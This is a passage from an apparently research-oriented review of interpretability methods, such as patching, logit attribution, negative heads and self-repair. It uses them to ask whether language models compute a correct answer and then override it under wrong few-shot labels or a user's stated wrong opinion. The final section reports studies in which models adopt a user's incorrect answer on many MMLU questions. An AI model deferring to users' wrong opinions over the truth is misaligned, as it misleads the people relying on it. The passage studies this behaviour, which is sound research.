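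The results also vary widely around the averages, with standard deviations close to 100 percentage points. Many individual patches therefore moved the score a long way in one direction or the other. Recovery here measures only the correct token's logit, so if the two runs differ mainly in the wrong token's logit, the gap in the denominator is small and the ratio becomes erratic.

The lens result isn't evidence of an override either. The wrong token is part of the input, and at its position the model predicts the next token. A tendency to repeat the last word would produce the same asymmetry. Consistent with this, the correct token scores higher in the lens when it is the one in the input. The study has no lens reading for the question alone, so we don't know whether the correct answer was ever ahead.

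A null result is more informative if recovery rises to 100% when whole states are patched but stays low when any single head or MLP is patched. This could mean that many components contribute to the override, that either of two components can cause it alone, or that the overriding component writes the same thing in both runs and the prompts differ in some other way.

### When the corruption sets off its own processing

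Patching compares a run on a clean prompt with a run on a corrupted one. Besides leading the model to a wrong answer, the corrupted prompt may require computation that the clean prompt doesn't. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied prompts with deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or with irrelevant sentences mixed in. The correct answer stayed the same, and the models often still gave it. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and two small attention-only models trained on undamaged number sequences.

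Garg and Beck patched clean states into the damaged run at damaged and undamaged positions separately, and measured the average change per position in the correct token's logit. At the first layer of the 10-layer attention-only model, the effect was about 20 times larger at damaged positions. By the fourth or fifth layer, undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the answer position. The effect shifted between positions in the same order in the large models. Probes also distinguished damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, starting in the earliest layers.

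They interpret this as a repair process that starts at the damaged words and passes its results on. If so, a clean patch at a damaged word restores the answer by making the repair unnecessary. A researcher could then mistake the layers that repair a misspelling for the layers that compute or lose the answer.

The patching results alone don't establish a special repair process. Replacing a damaged word comes too late once other positions have read it, so the effect would move in the same way if the model only passed the damage along. The effect's concentration at the answer position is also partly guaranteed, because no other position can affect the output after the last layer. No experiment showed that clean runs lack the same processing.

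Comparing successes with failures is more useful for studying errors. Garg and Beck moved the state at the answer position from its clean value towards its damaged one and compared the actual change in the logit with a gradient estimate. When they moved the state a quarter of the way, the estimate was close whether the model recovered or failed. When they moved it the whole way, the estimate's error was up to 6 to 8 times larger for failures than for recoveries. Attribution patching relies on the same kind of estimate, so it may be least accurate on the prompts where a model loses the correct answer.

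A user's opinion may also trigger other processing, such as identifying which option the user means. Prompts in which the user gives a wrong opinion but the model still answers correctly are a useful control. If a component matters as much in those prompts as in ones where the model repeats the wrong opinion, it is probably processing the opinion rather than overriding the answer.

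## Which components push the correct answer down?

Activation patching compares two runs, so it misses a head that lowers the correct answer's logit by the same amount in both. Direct logit attribution can find such a head because it needs only one run. It divides the final logit difference among the components that wrote to the answer position.

### Splitting the logit difference

If component $j$ adds the vector $o_j$ to the residual stream at the answer position, its contribution is

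$$\text{DLA}_j = \frac{(u_c - u_w)\cdot o_j}{s},$$

where $s$ is the final normalisation scale of that run. Using the same $s$ for every component makes the contributions add up to the model's logit difference. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly and its logits split as follows.

| Component | Correct answer's logit | Wrong answer's logit | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and early layers | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
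| Middle head | +3.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Late head | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Late MLP | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The late head and the late MLP each reduce the logit difference by 1.5, but only the head lowers the correct answer's logit, while the MLP raises the rival answer's logit.

The table doesn't show what would happen without the middle head. If the late head writes its −1.5 only in response to the middle head's output, removing the middle head removes both contributions, and the logit difference falls by 0.5 instead of 2. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call the change of 2 the direct effect and the change of 0.5 the total effect in *The Hydra Effect*. The split also assigns no contribution to a head that affects the answer only through a later head, like the earlier head in the path-patching example.

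### Heads that write against the right name

The best-known suppressing components are the two Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found them while tracing how the model completes the sentences about John and Mary, as described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56 logits.

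The researchers used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the output with the one it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names. This sharply lowered the logit difference for the three main Name Movers but raised it for heads 10.7 and 11.10 (head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, counting from zero). Those two heads therefore normally lower the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's.

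The researchers then tested what the two heads write when they attend to a name. They passed names through each head's weights and found that 98% of the names were among the five tokens the head lowered most, compared with 12% for an average head. The two heads therefore lower whichever name they attend to. In this task they attend to the correct name, so they push the correct answer down while the model is answering correctly.

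### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering the word's logit, which raises the probability of the correct word, "war". In the name task, the predicted token is correct, and the same mechanism lowers its logit too.

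The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, when earlier layers predict the token, the head matches that same token more strongly than any other token that could appear earlier in the text.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens rated most likely to come next, and they kept only the part of its output that lowers those tokens. They compared the result with mean ablation of the head's direct effect:

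$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{mean}}},$$

where each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. The answer was 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where mean ablation changed the predictions most, it was 88.1%. These figures describe shares of the head's effect on the output, so they don't mean that the head suppresses copying on 76.9% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues also do not explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

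Evidence from other models is more limited. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads whose weights best fit copy suppression are among the three that push the correct name down the most. Pythia models show weaker signs of copy suppression, and the researchers have no mechanistic explanation for it in those models.

In a multiple-choice prompt, both the correct option and the one the user suggests appear earlier in the text. A copy-suppressing head would tend to lower whichever of the two the earlier layers predict more strongly, whereas a false induction head copies a wrong label from the prompt's examples. A researcher who finds a copy-suppressing head lowering the correct answer should check whether it also lowers the wrong answer when that one is ahead.

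### Why training might favour suppression

Wang and colleagues speculate that negative heads reduce the loss from confident mistakes. Suppose earlier layers give a copied token a probability of 98%, but it is the right continuation 80% of the time. If all the remaining probability goes to the token that is right in the other 20% of cases, the average training loss, $-\log p$ of the token that actually follows, is 0.80. A head that lowers the copied token's logit by 2.5 reduces that token's probability to 80% and the average loss to 0.50.

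In this example, the head lowers the correct answer's probability four times out of five, raising the loss from 0.02 to 0.22. The benefit comes from the remaining fifth, where the loss falls from 3.9 to 1.6. The copied token remains the most likely prediction in every case, so the head improves the model's calibration without changing its answers.

McDougall and colleagues report results that fit this account. Most heads in GPT-2 small make its predictions more concentrated and more overconfident, while head 10.7 and the other negative heads do the reverse. But in the same appendix, they say that removing head 10.7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. If the head reduces confidence, removing it should make the model more confident, so one of these statements must be wrong.

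The researchers did not test why the heads form, and they note that better calibration could be a side effect. The heads might instead develop to correct early layers that copy too readily. Training checkpoints could help decide this by showing whether negative heads appear at the same time as copying heads. Another theory is that the heads compensate for GPT-2's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which encourages it to repeat the current token. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models have separate matrices and still have negative heads.

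A component can suppress the correct answer without being faulty. To attribute an error to it, researchers need to show that it suppresses the correct answer more strongly on prompts the model gets wrong than on matched prompts it gets right. They need to make the same comparison for the late MLPs suspected of causing letter-counting errors.

### Neurons that lower tokens or confidence

Individual neurons can also lower the logits of particular tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared each neuron's output vector with the unembedding directions of all tokens. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower them for such a set. In five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds, prediction neurons became increasingly common after the middle layers, then the balance shifted suddenly towards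 suppression neurons at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

These neurons could lower a token's logit in the last layers even on prompts that contain nothing misleading. But the weights alone don't show how often the neurons fire, or whether the tokens they lower are correct. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), set to zero the neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. This changed the output much more than zeroing other neurons did, especially in early layers. The study measured the change by KL divergence, so it doesn't show whether the correct token gained or lost probability.

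Late neurons that regulate confidence through the normalisation scale rarely change which of two answers ranks higher. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in ordinary text. When a model is less confident, its predictions tend to lie closer to those frequencies.

Such a neuron could reverse the ranking of two answers if the wrong one is a much more common token. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.3 logits, but the wrong one is ten times as common. Adding 0.2 times the natural logarithm of each token's frequency raises the wrong answer by 0.46 logits relative to the correct one, which puts it ahead. The neuron would have responded to low confidence, with no information about which answer was right.

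### Self-repair

Removing a component often changes the output less than its direct effect would predict, because later components change their own outputs in response. McGrath and colleagues measured this in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP at the last token with its outputs from 15 other prompts, then measured how much each later layer's direct effect on the model's top token changed.

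In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to that token, and later MLPs that had been lowering the token's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a component's direct effect predicted 92% of the variance in the response to removing it. That figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the effect was restored. Nearly all the response at that layer came from MLPs lowering the token's logit less.

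Chinchilla 7B compensates in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Researchers had suspected that dropout caused this behavior.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

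where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many late heads in Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair on a million tokens of text, and the researchers found the same in other model families. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for one head. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose when the researchers removed a head that had been promoting it. A fixed correction, such as adding back 70%, would therefore not recover a component's direct effect on a particular prompt.

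Part of the compensation comes from normalisation. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream shortens the residual vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the enlargement is 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda saw such an enlargement on 90.66% of the tokens where one late head had its highest direct effect. The share was 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

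They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after capping each measurement between 0 and 100%. They treat this figure as rough, and elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. This problem affects the logit difference less when the two answers' logits are close. If the correct answer leads by 1 and the head supplies 0.5 of that lead, removing the head leaves 0.5, which a 2% enlargement raises to 0.51. The measured drop is then 0.49, almost the full 0.5.

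Negative heads also contribute to self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small, the negative heads had less of a prediction to suppress, so they lowered the correct name less. This accounted for 39% of the compensation from later heads. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which attend more to the correct name when the Name Movers stop copying it, and then copy it themselves.

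Self-repair can hide the component responsible for an override. Head 10.7 suppresses a token before head 11.10 does, leaving 11.10 less to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the token more. Suppose 10.7 lowers the correct answer by 2 logits and 11.10 lowers it by 0.5. If 11.10 lowers it by 1.5 once 10.7 is gone, removing 10.7 raises the correct answer by only 1 logit, half of 10.7's direct effect, and the correct answer may still score below the wrong one.

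Removing both heads together would raise the answer by 2.5. Changing only head 10.7's direct path to the output, while holding later components at their original values, gives its direct effect of 2. Rushing and Nanda recommend this kind of path patching, along with holding the normalisation scale fixed and avoiding zero ablation. The direct effect is suited to measuring what the head wrote in the original run, and the total effect to measuring how much removing it would help.

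### Erasing components and false suppressors

A component can also have a large negative contribution because it cancels an earlier component's output. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons in the last MLP layer do much of this canceling. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for the loss of one late head made up for at least 10% of the head's effect in more than 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the most compensating neuron usually pushed the correct token down even though its MLP layer as a whole nearly always pushed it up, so an attribution by layer would miss that neuron. The neurons also differed between prompts, and none was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

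*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) shows how such cancellation produces misleading results. In a four-layer model, the researchers measured how much of one first-layer head's output $b$ remained in a later residual stream $a$ with the ratio $(a\cdot b)/\lVert b\rVert^2$. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads together wrote the negative of about 90.7% of $b$. When the researchers hid $b$ from these six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to $b$.

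On prompts from the training data, the researchers split the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens into contributions from individual components. The first head's contribution and the erasing heads' contribution had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent effect. Someone searching for an override could see the first head promote a correct answer and later heads push it down, even though the later heads were only removing a signal the model had already used.

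The signal may have nothing to do with the answer. The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and direct logit attribution indicates that the first head helps. But when Janiak and colleagues gave that head unrelated text as input, it contributed just as much to "bottom". Other heads with large contributions lost most of theirs under the same test. Janiak and colleagues therefore recommend also using activation patching and prompts with different correct answers. Their example comes from one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

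*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some cancellation is routine in larger models. The researchers compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, the average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. If the two vectors have equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the later layer cancels 20% of the earlier one's contribution. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

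To test whether the next layer was responding to the earlier one, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. Among the directions that carried the largest shares of the earlier contribution, the next layer tended to cancel some almost completely and strengthen others by about half. Those directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance, so the pattern may not hold for the rest.

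Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this. If they are right, a correct answer that ranks first in the logit lens at a single layer and disappears at the next may have been one candidate among several. Ranking first for several layers would be better evidence that the model had selected it.

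However, this finding doesn't directly explain late overrides. The opposition is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and the researchers measured it over whole vectors, without checking how much it affects the scores of particular answers. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2, the source of most of the detailed evidence on negative heads, so it is unclear how much of the cancellation in a model such as Llama 3 comes from anything like copy suppression.

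## Do wrong examples in a prompt make a model abandon a correct answer?

A few-shot prompt gives a model several solved examples before the question. For instance, the examples might be "onions: plant/vegetable" and "hockey: sport", and the question "horse:". When the examples have wrong labels, the model often answers wrongly, even if it can classify the last item without any examples. Researchers can change the labels, keep the question the same, and look for the layer where the answer changes.

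In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt tested this with 11 models of 410 million to 20 billion parameters and 14 text classification datasets, covering topics such as film reviews, hate speech and news. Their main condition permutes the labels consistently. For example, all business stories might be labelled "science" and all science stories "world". With 40 such examples, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate than with 40 correct ones. The drop was 15 points with random labels and 12 with half of the labels permuted. On datasets with more than two labels, the model's preference for the permuted label doubled as the number of examples grew to 40, which shows that it was copying the pattern and not just getting confused.

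In the early layers, the logit lens gives similar accuracy for prompts with correct labels and prompts with permuted ones. The two accuracies then diverge at the critical layer, defined as the layer where the gap between them first reaches half its final size. The critical layer falls between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. After that, accuracy tends to rise with correct labels and fall with permuted ones.

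### How much does stopping early recover?

If late layers override correct answers, reading the prediction before those layers should raise accuracy. The table shows average accuracy over the 14 datasets for three models.

| Model | Last layer kept | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, stopped early | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
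| GPT2-XL | 30 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clearly larger than the noise. Llama-2-7B, which is not in the table, did better on all 14 datasets when stopped at layer 19 than when run in full.

Even in GPT-J, late override explains only part of the lost accuracy. At layer 16, accuracy was already 16 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, which is more than half of the final 28-point gap. On the questions behind this early gap, the wrong examples may have kept the correct answer from forming. After layer 16, accuracy fell 10 points with permuted labels and rose 1.5 points with correct ones. These are net changes, so they don't show how many questions went from right to wrong.

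The scores are also calibrated, so a prediction can count as correct even if another label ranks higher. Without calibration, GPT-J's readings at earlier layers were much noisier and on some datasets no better than the baseline, although accuracy still peaked before the last layer on most of them. The wording of the prompt matters too. The researchers tried 15 prompt formats for one set of film reviews, and accuracy rose and then fell in 10.

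### False induction heads

Attention causes almost all of the accuracy loss in GPT-J's late layers. With permuted labels, zeroing only the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy to 47.6%, nearly as much as removing those layers completely. Zeroing only the MLPs raised it to 38.0%.

Halawi and colleagues suspected heads that copy the label from earlier examples of the same class. They call these false induction heads, after the induction heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. When the last item is "beet", such a head attends to the wrong label "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". To find these heads, the researchers computed a prefix-matching score,

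$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} A_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the head's attention from the last item to the label of example $i$, and $K$ is the number of labels. With three labels, a head that gives 0.8 of its attention to labels from the same class and 0.1 to the rest scores 0.75. A head that gives 0.3 to each class scores zero.

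The researchers chose the five GPT-J heads, about 1% of the total, with the highest scores on a toy task about vegetables, sports and animals. They then set the outputs of those heads to zero on the 14 other datasets. This shrank the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with permuted labels by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points.

Removing five random heads did much less to narrow the gap. On one topic-classification dataset with permuted labels, removing the chosen heads narrowed the gap by 31.8%, while removing the random heads widened it by 1.1%. With random labels, the gap narrowed by an average of 31.5% for the chosen heads and widened by an average of 18.7% for the random ones. With half of the labels permuted, it narrowed by an average of 15.1% and widened by an average of 16.5%. But the comparison uses only one set of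 random heads, and on a paraphrase dataset that set narrowed the gap by 23%. Testing more random sets would have shown how often this happens by chance.

To check that the five heads promote the labels they attend to, the researchers applied the final normalisation and unembedding to each head's output on its own. On average, the heads raised the permuted label by 6.5 logits more than the correct one. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04. The 6.5 figure shows the direction of the effect but probably exaggerates its size, because a single head's output is usually much smaller than the full residual stream and normalising it separately enlarges it. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem.

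Removing the five heads left most of the gap. Other heads probably contribute, since removing 15, 35 or 75 heads on the toy task helped more than removing five. The researchers point out that zero ablation can itself lower accuracy, and suggest mean ablation for future work.

### A wrong answer or a second step?

Because the permuted labels are consistent, a model that follows them is arguably responding to the prompt correctly. Halawi and colleagues tested whether GPT-J was simply learning new names for the classes. If so, they reasoned, the logit lens should give the same results with labels unrelated to the task. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and again gave the model wrong examples. Stopping early then did no better than chance, whereas it had beaten chance with the original words. They conclude that the true meaning of the labels matters.

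That result also fits another explanation. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, describe permuted labels as a two-step task: the model first classifies the text, then applies the permutation. The first step would favour "Positive" for a good review, but we have no reason to expect it to favour "A" or "B".

Ye and colleagues tested a similar task with Gemma-2 9B, using examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5". After 16 examples, the model gave the sum plus one on 86% of problems. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six late attention heads with the outputs those heads produced when the same problem followed ordinary sums. With this change, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same with six random heads had little effect.

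The inserted outputs came from a run that answers with the ordinary sum, so they might have supplied that sum. A second test suggests that the heads instead carry the instruction to add one. The researchers took the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones from the altered-addition run and added them to a run where the prompt only asks the model to repeat a digit. This raised the prediction by one. Each head contributed differently, and one, for example, promoted the digit above the input, while one of the weaker heads suppressed the input digit itself.

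If this account is right, the ordinary answer loses its lead because later layers use it to compute a different answer. The logit difference would still change sign, as in any late override, but the model would be using what it knows. Ye and colleagues warn that removing such heads could harm useful abilities, because the same six heads also help Gemma with a letter-shifting cipher and addition in base 8.

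Model size may affect how far the second step goes. According to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), earlier research found that models the size of GPT-3 can eventually adopt flipped labels, but smaller ones can't. The models in *Overthinking the Truth* are all much smaller than GPT-3, so larger models might follow permuted labels more completely.

### One wrong example among correct ones

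The task is still clear when only one example in a prompt is wrong. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studied this case in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks that the models could solve only with examples, such as inferring which arithmetic operation the examples use. One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58. In Qwen3-4B, 81% of the answers that changed from correct to wrong followed the wrong example's operation.

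For the logit lens, the researchers asked the model to name the operation. Neither the correct nor the wrong operation had any noticeable probability until the late layers, where both rose together. The correct operation averaged 0.15 at one of those layers and 0.39 at the last layer, while the wrong one averaged 0.13 and 0.22. The wrong operation never took a meaningful lead on average. Individual prompts may still have switched from the correct operation to the wrong one, but the averages show no sign that the correct operation took an early lead and then lost it.

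In the same readings, the correct operation's probability drops at the same layer near the end of the model both with one wrong example and with only correct ones. With one wrong example, it falls from 0.52 to 0.05 and then recovers to 0.39. With only correct examples, it falls from 0.62 to 0.23 and then recovers to 0.53. Without this second run as a control, the drop could be mistaken for temporary suppression by the wrong example.

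Jiao and colleagues also masked the heads that shifted most strongly from the correct operation to the wrong one, which were mostly in late layers. Masking five of them raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 10.3% relative to its starting value, while masking five random heads lowered it by 0.9%. In the other three models, masking five such heads raised accuracy by less than 2%.

### Eight examples with the same label

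*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger reversal, from nearly 100% accuracy at the middle layers to 0% at the last layer. In the main task, the model sees eight labeled examples, then reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and has to answer "dog" or "cat". In the uniform condition, all eight examples are labeled "cat" and the question describes a dog. In the control, the labels are balanced. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters answered 0% to 12% of questions correctly with uniform labels, and 51% to 86% in the control.

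Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Accuracy was close to 100% in both conditions at layers 9 to 11. With uniform labels, accuracy then fell to 0% by layer 14, while the control ended at 49%. Liu concludes that the model encodes the correct answer in the middle layers and overrides it in the upper ones.

The lens may score 100% in both conditions at layers 9 to 11 simply because it ranks "dog" above "cat" there regardless of the description. Liu scores only questions about dogs and counts an answer as correct when "dog" has a higher probability than "cat", so this preference alone would produce a perfect score. Such a preference is plausible because Belrose and colleagues found that the lens can favour some tokens until the very end of a network.

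Lens readings on questions about cats would distinguish the two explanations. The lens should put "cat" ahead if the model has worked out the answer by layer 10, but its accuracy should be close to 0% if it simply favours "dog". Liu ran the reverse test, with eight "dog" labels and descriptions of cats, but reports only the final accuracy and no lens readings. The final accuracy was 0% to 10% in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

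If the lens is right about layers 9 to 11, the model also loses the correct answer on about half of the questions in the control, where the labels are balanced. The uniform labels would then explain only the other half of the fall. If the lens is merely biased towards "dog", the model may not have had the correct answer at those layers, and 49% is about what guessing between two labels would give.

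One result does support Liu's interpretation. Without examples, the Pythia, Llama and larger Qwen models scored 90% to 100%, which suggests that they can recognise a dog from its description. But if this test also scored only questions about dogs, a general preference for the word "dog" would produce the same scores.

Liu responds to the objection about bias by arguing that both conditions use the same lens and target word, so any bias affects them equally. This supports the claim that the conditions differ in the upper layers, where one ends at 0% and the other at 49%. That final difference is real because the lens at the last layer is the model's output. But the argument doesn't show that the model had encoded "dog" at layers 9 to 11, because a constant bias toward "dog" would also produce the equally high accuracy in both conditions that Liu treats as the critical observation.

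### What the patches restored

Liu also argues that the causal claim rests on activation patching, which doesn't use the lens. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs at layers 7, 10 and 11 from the control run on the same question into the uniform run, at the answer position. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the control. Of all 560 possible sets of three layers, only one recovered more, and the average recovery was 18%. These three layers therefore carry most of the labels' effect.

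That difference may reflect the labels in the examples rather than a correct answer. The label "dog" appears in the control examples but not in the uniform ones, so heads that copy labels would make "dog" more likely in the control whether the question describes a dog or a cat. A model that guessed between the two labels would give each a probability of just under 0.5, close to the control's 0.443. The patch may have made "dog" an option again without restoring any knowledge about the animal.

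Several of Liu's other results suggest the same thing. When the examples had nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. Liu describes this as suppression, but the nonsense labels may just have failed to raise the probability, since in a version of the task with four animals, the correct label's probability was also at most 0.2% without any examples. When the last of the eight examples had the label "dog", accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. Every scored question was about a dog, so copying the most recent label would give a perfect score. Repeating the patch on questions about cats would show whether it restores the correct answer or only makes "dog" more likely.

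In Llama-3.2-1B, patching the five most effective layers recovered 89% of the gap. Three of them, layers 7, 9 and 10, come before the fall in the lens curve. These three could be bringing in information about the labels that later layers act on, so the result is consistent with an override, but it doesn't confirm the location that the lens suggests.

Liu also cites 100% recovery from patching all 16 layers. As with a whole-state patch after the last layer, the method guarantees this result, because the examples can affect the answer position only through attention.

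### Why removing the heads did not help

Liu then patched individual heads in Pythia-1B. Replacing the outputs of four heads, in layers 7, 8 and 10, with their outputs from the control run recovered 87.6% of the gap. But setting heads to zero left the probability of "dog" near zero and also lowered accuracy in the control. Liu concludes that the four heads are sufficient to restore the answer but not necessary for the error, and suggests that other heads compensate when these are removed.

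Part of the contrast may come from comparing different heads. Liu chose the heads to remove by direct logit attribution, which ranked head 5 of layer 10 and head 2 of layer 11 highest. Only the first is among the four patched heads. Liu writes in the discussion that removing the four heads had no effect, but the results section describes only the removal of the heads found by attribution.

Patching and removing the same heads can give different results even without compensation. Suppose four heads lower "dog" relative to "cat" by 3 logits with uniform labels and raise it by 2 in the control, while everything else lowers it by 2 in both runs.

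| Run | Four heads | Everything else | Logit difference | Share for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform labels | −3 | −2 | −5 | 0.7% |
| Uniform labels, control outputs patched in | +2 | −2 | 0 | 50% |
| Uniform labels, heads set to zero | 0 | −2 | −2 | 12% |
| Control | +2 | −2 | 0 | 50% |
| Control, heads set to zero | 0 | −2 | −2 | 12% |

Patching replaces a push towards "cat" with one towards "dog", whereas removal only takes away the push towards "cat". Removal also lowers "dog" in the control, because the same heads promote it there. This matches Liu's description of them as heads that promote labels in general. If later heads also compensated by lowering "dog" by another 2 logits, removal would leave it with a share of only 2% in the uniform run, close to what Liu observed.

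### Which study has better evidence of an override?

The main difference is that Halawi and colleagues scored questions from every class and corrected for constant preferences, so a lens that favours one word can't explain their results. GPT-J's middle layers carried information about the correct label, and its late attention heads lowered accuracy when the examples had permuted labels. Removing five of those heads improved accuracy without bringing in anything from a run with correct examples. This is good evidence that late heads turn some right answers into wrong ones, but the net loss was only about 10 points, and calibrated accuracy doesn't guarantee that the correct label ranked first beforehand.

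Liu has good evidence that the labels in the examples determine which words the model chooses between, and that a few attention layers carry this effect in Pythia-1B. The evidence that the model first computes "dog" is much weaker. A simple test would be to take lens readings for descriptions of cats, starting with balanced labels. If "cat" ranked higher than "dog" on nearly all of them at layers 9 to 11, Liu's result would become the stronger of the two, because almost every answer would switch from right to wrong without any need for calibration. If "dog" ranked higher on them too, the lens curve would be no evidence of an override.

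## Does a user's wrong opinion overwrite the correct answer or keep it from forming?

A user who writes "I believe the right answer is B" gives the model a claim about the question but no examples to imitate. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang and colleagues measured how often models go along with such a claim. They tested seven models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. Each question appeared once on its own and once after an opinion that named one of the three wrong options, picked at random.

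When given the user's opinion, the models chose the user's option on 63.7% of questions on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1% across models. This overstates how often the opinion displaced a correct answer, because it includes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. Even a model that ignored the opinion and guessed would agree with the user a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues counted only questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reliably answered correctly without an opinion. They tried all three wrong opinions for each question, and at least one changed the model's answer on 32.8% of the questions.

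### What the layer curves show

Wang and colleagues tracked the answer across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their decision score, which rescales the lens logits of the four options so that the lowest scores 0 and the highest 1. Up to layer 10, the correct option and the wrong one score about the same, with or without the opinion. Between layers 16 and 19, the scores separate, and the correct option scores higher on the plain question while the wrong one scores higher when the opinion is included. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this shift happens at about layer 22.

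Wang and colleagues recognise that the correct option never gains a clear lead when the prompt includes the user's opinion. Despite the paper's title, the curve therefore suggests that the opinion keeps the correct answer from forming rather than overwriting it.

An average curve could still hide a minority of overrides, especially if it mixes questions on which the model gave in to the opinion with questions on which it didn't. For example, *Not Just RLHF* lists no layer at which the average lens curves separated for a single user's assertion, which the model gave in to on 44% of questions. The curves did separate, at layers 14 to 17, when simulated peers pressed for a wrong answer and the model gave in on 81% to 99.75% of questions.

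Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting only questions on which the opinion changed Llama's answer. In both runs, the lens gives each of the four letters about 25% of their combined probability up to layer 16, so the correct letter has no early lead here either. After that, the correct letter rises in the plain run, and the user's letter rises in the run with the opinion.

### A patch at the last layer

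To test whether the late layers cause the agreement, Wang and colleagues patched layer 32, where they say the KL divergence between the two runs peaks. Elsewhere they put the peak at around layer 23. Both could be roughly right if the divergence starts to rise near layer 23 and keeps rising to the end.

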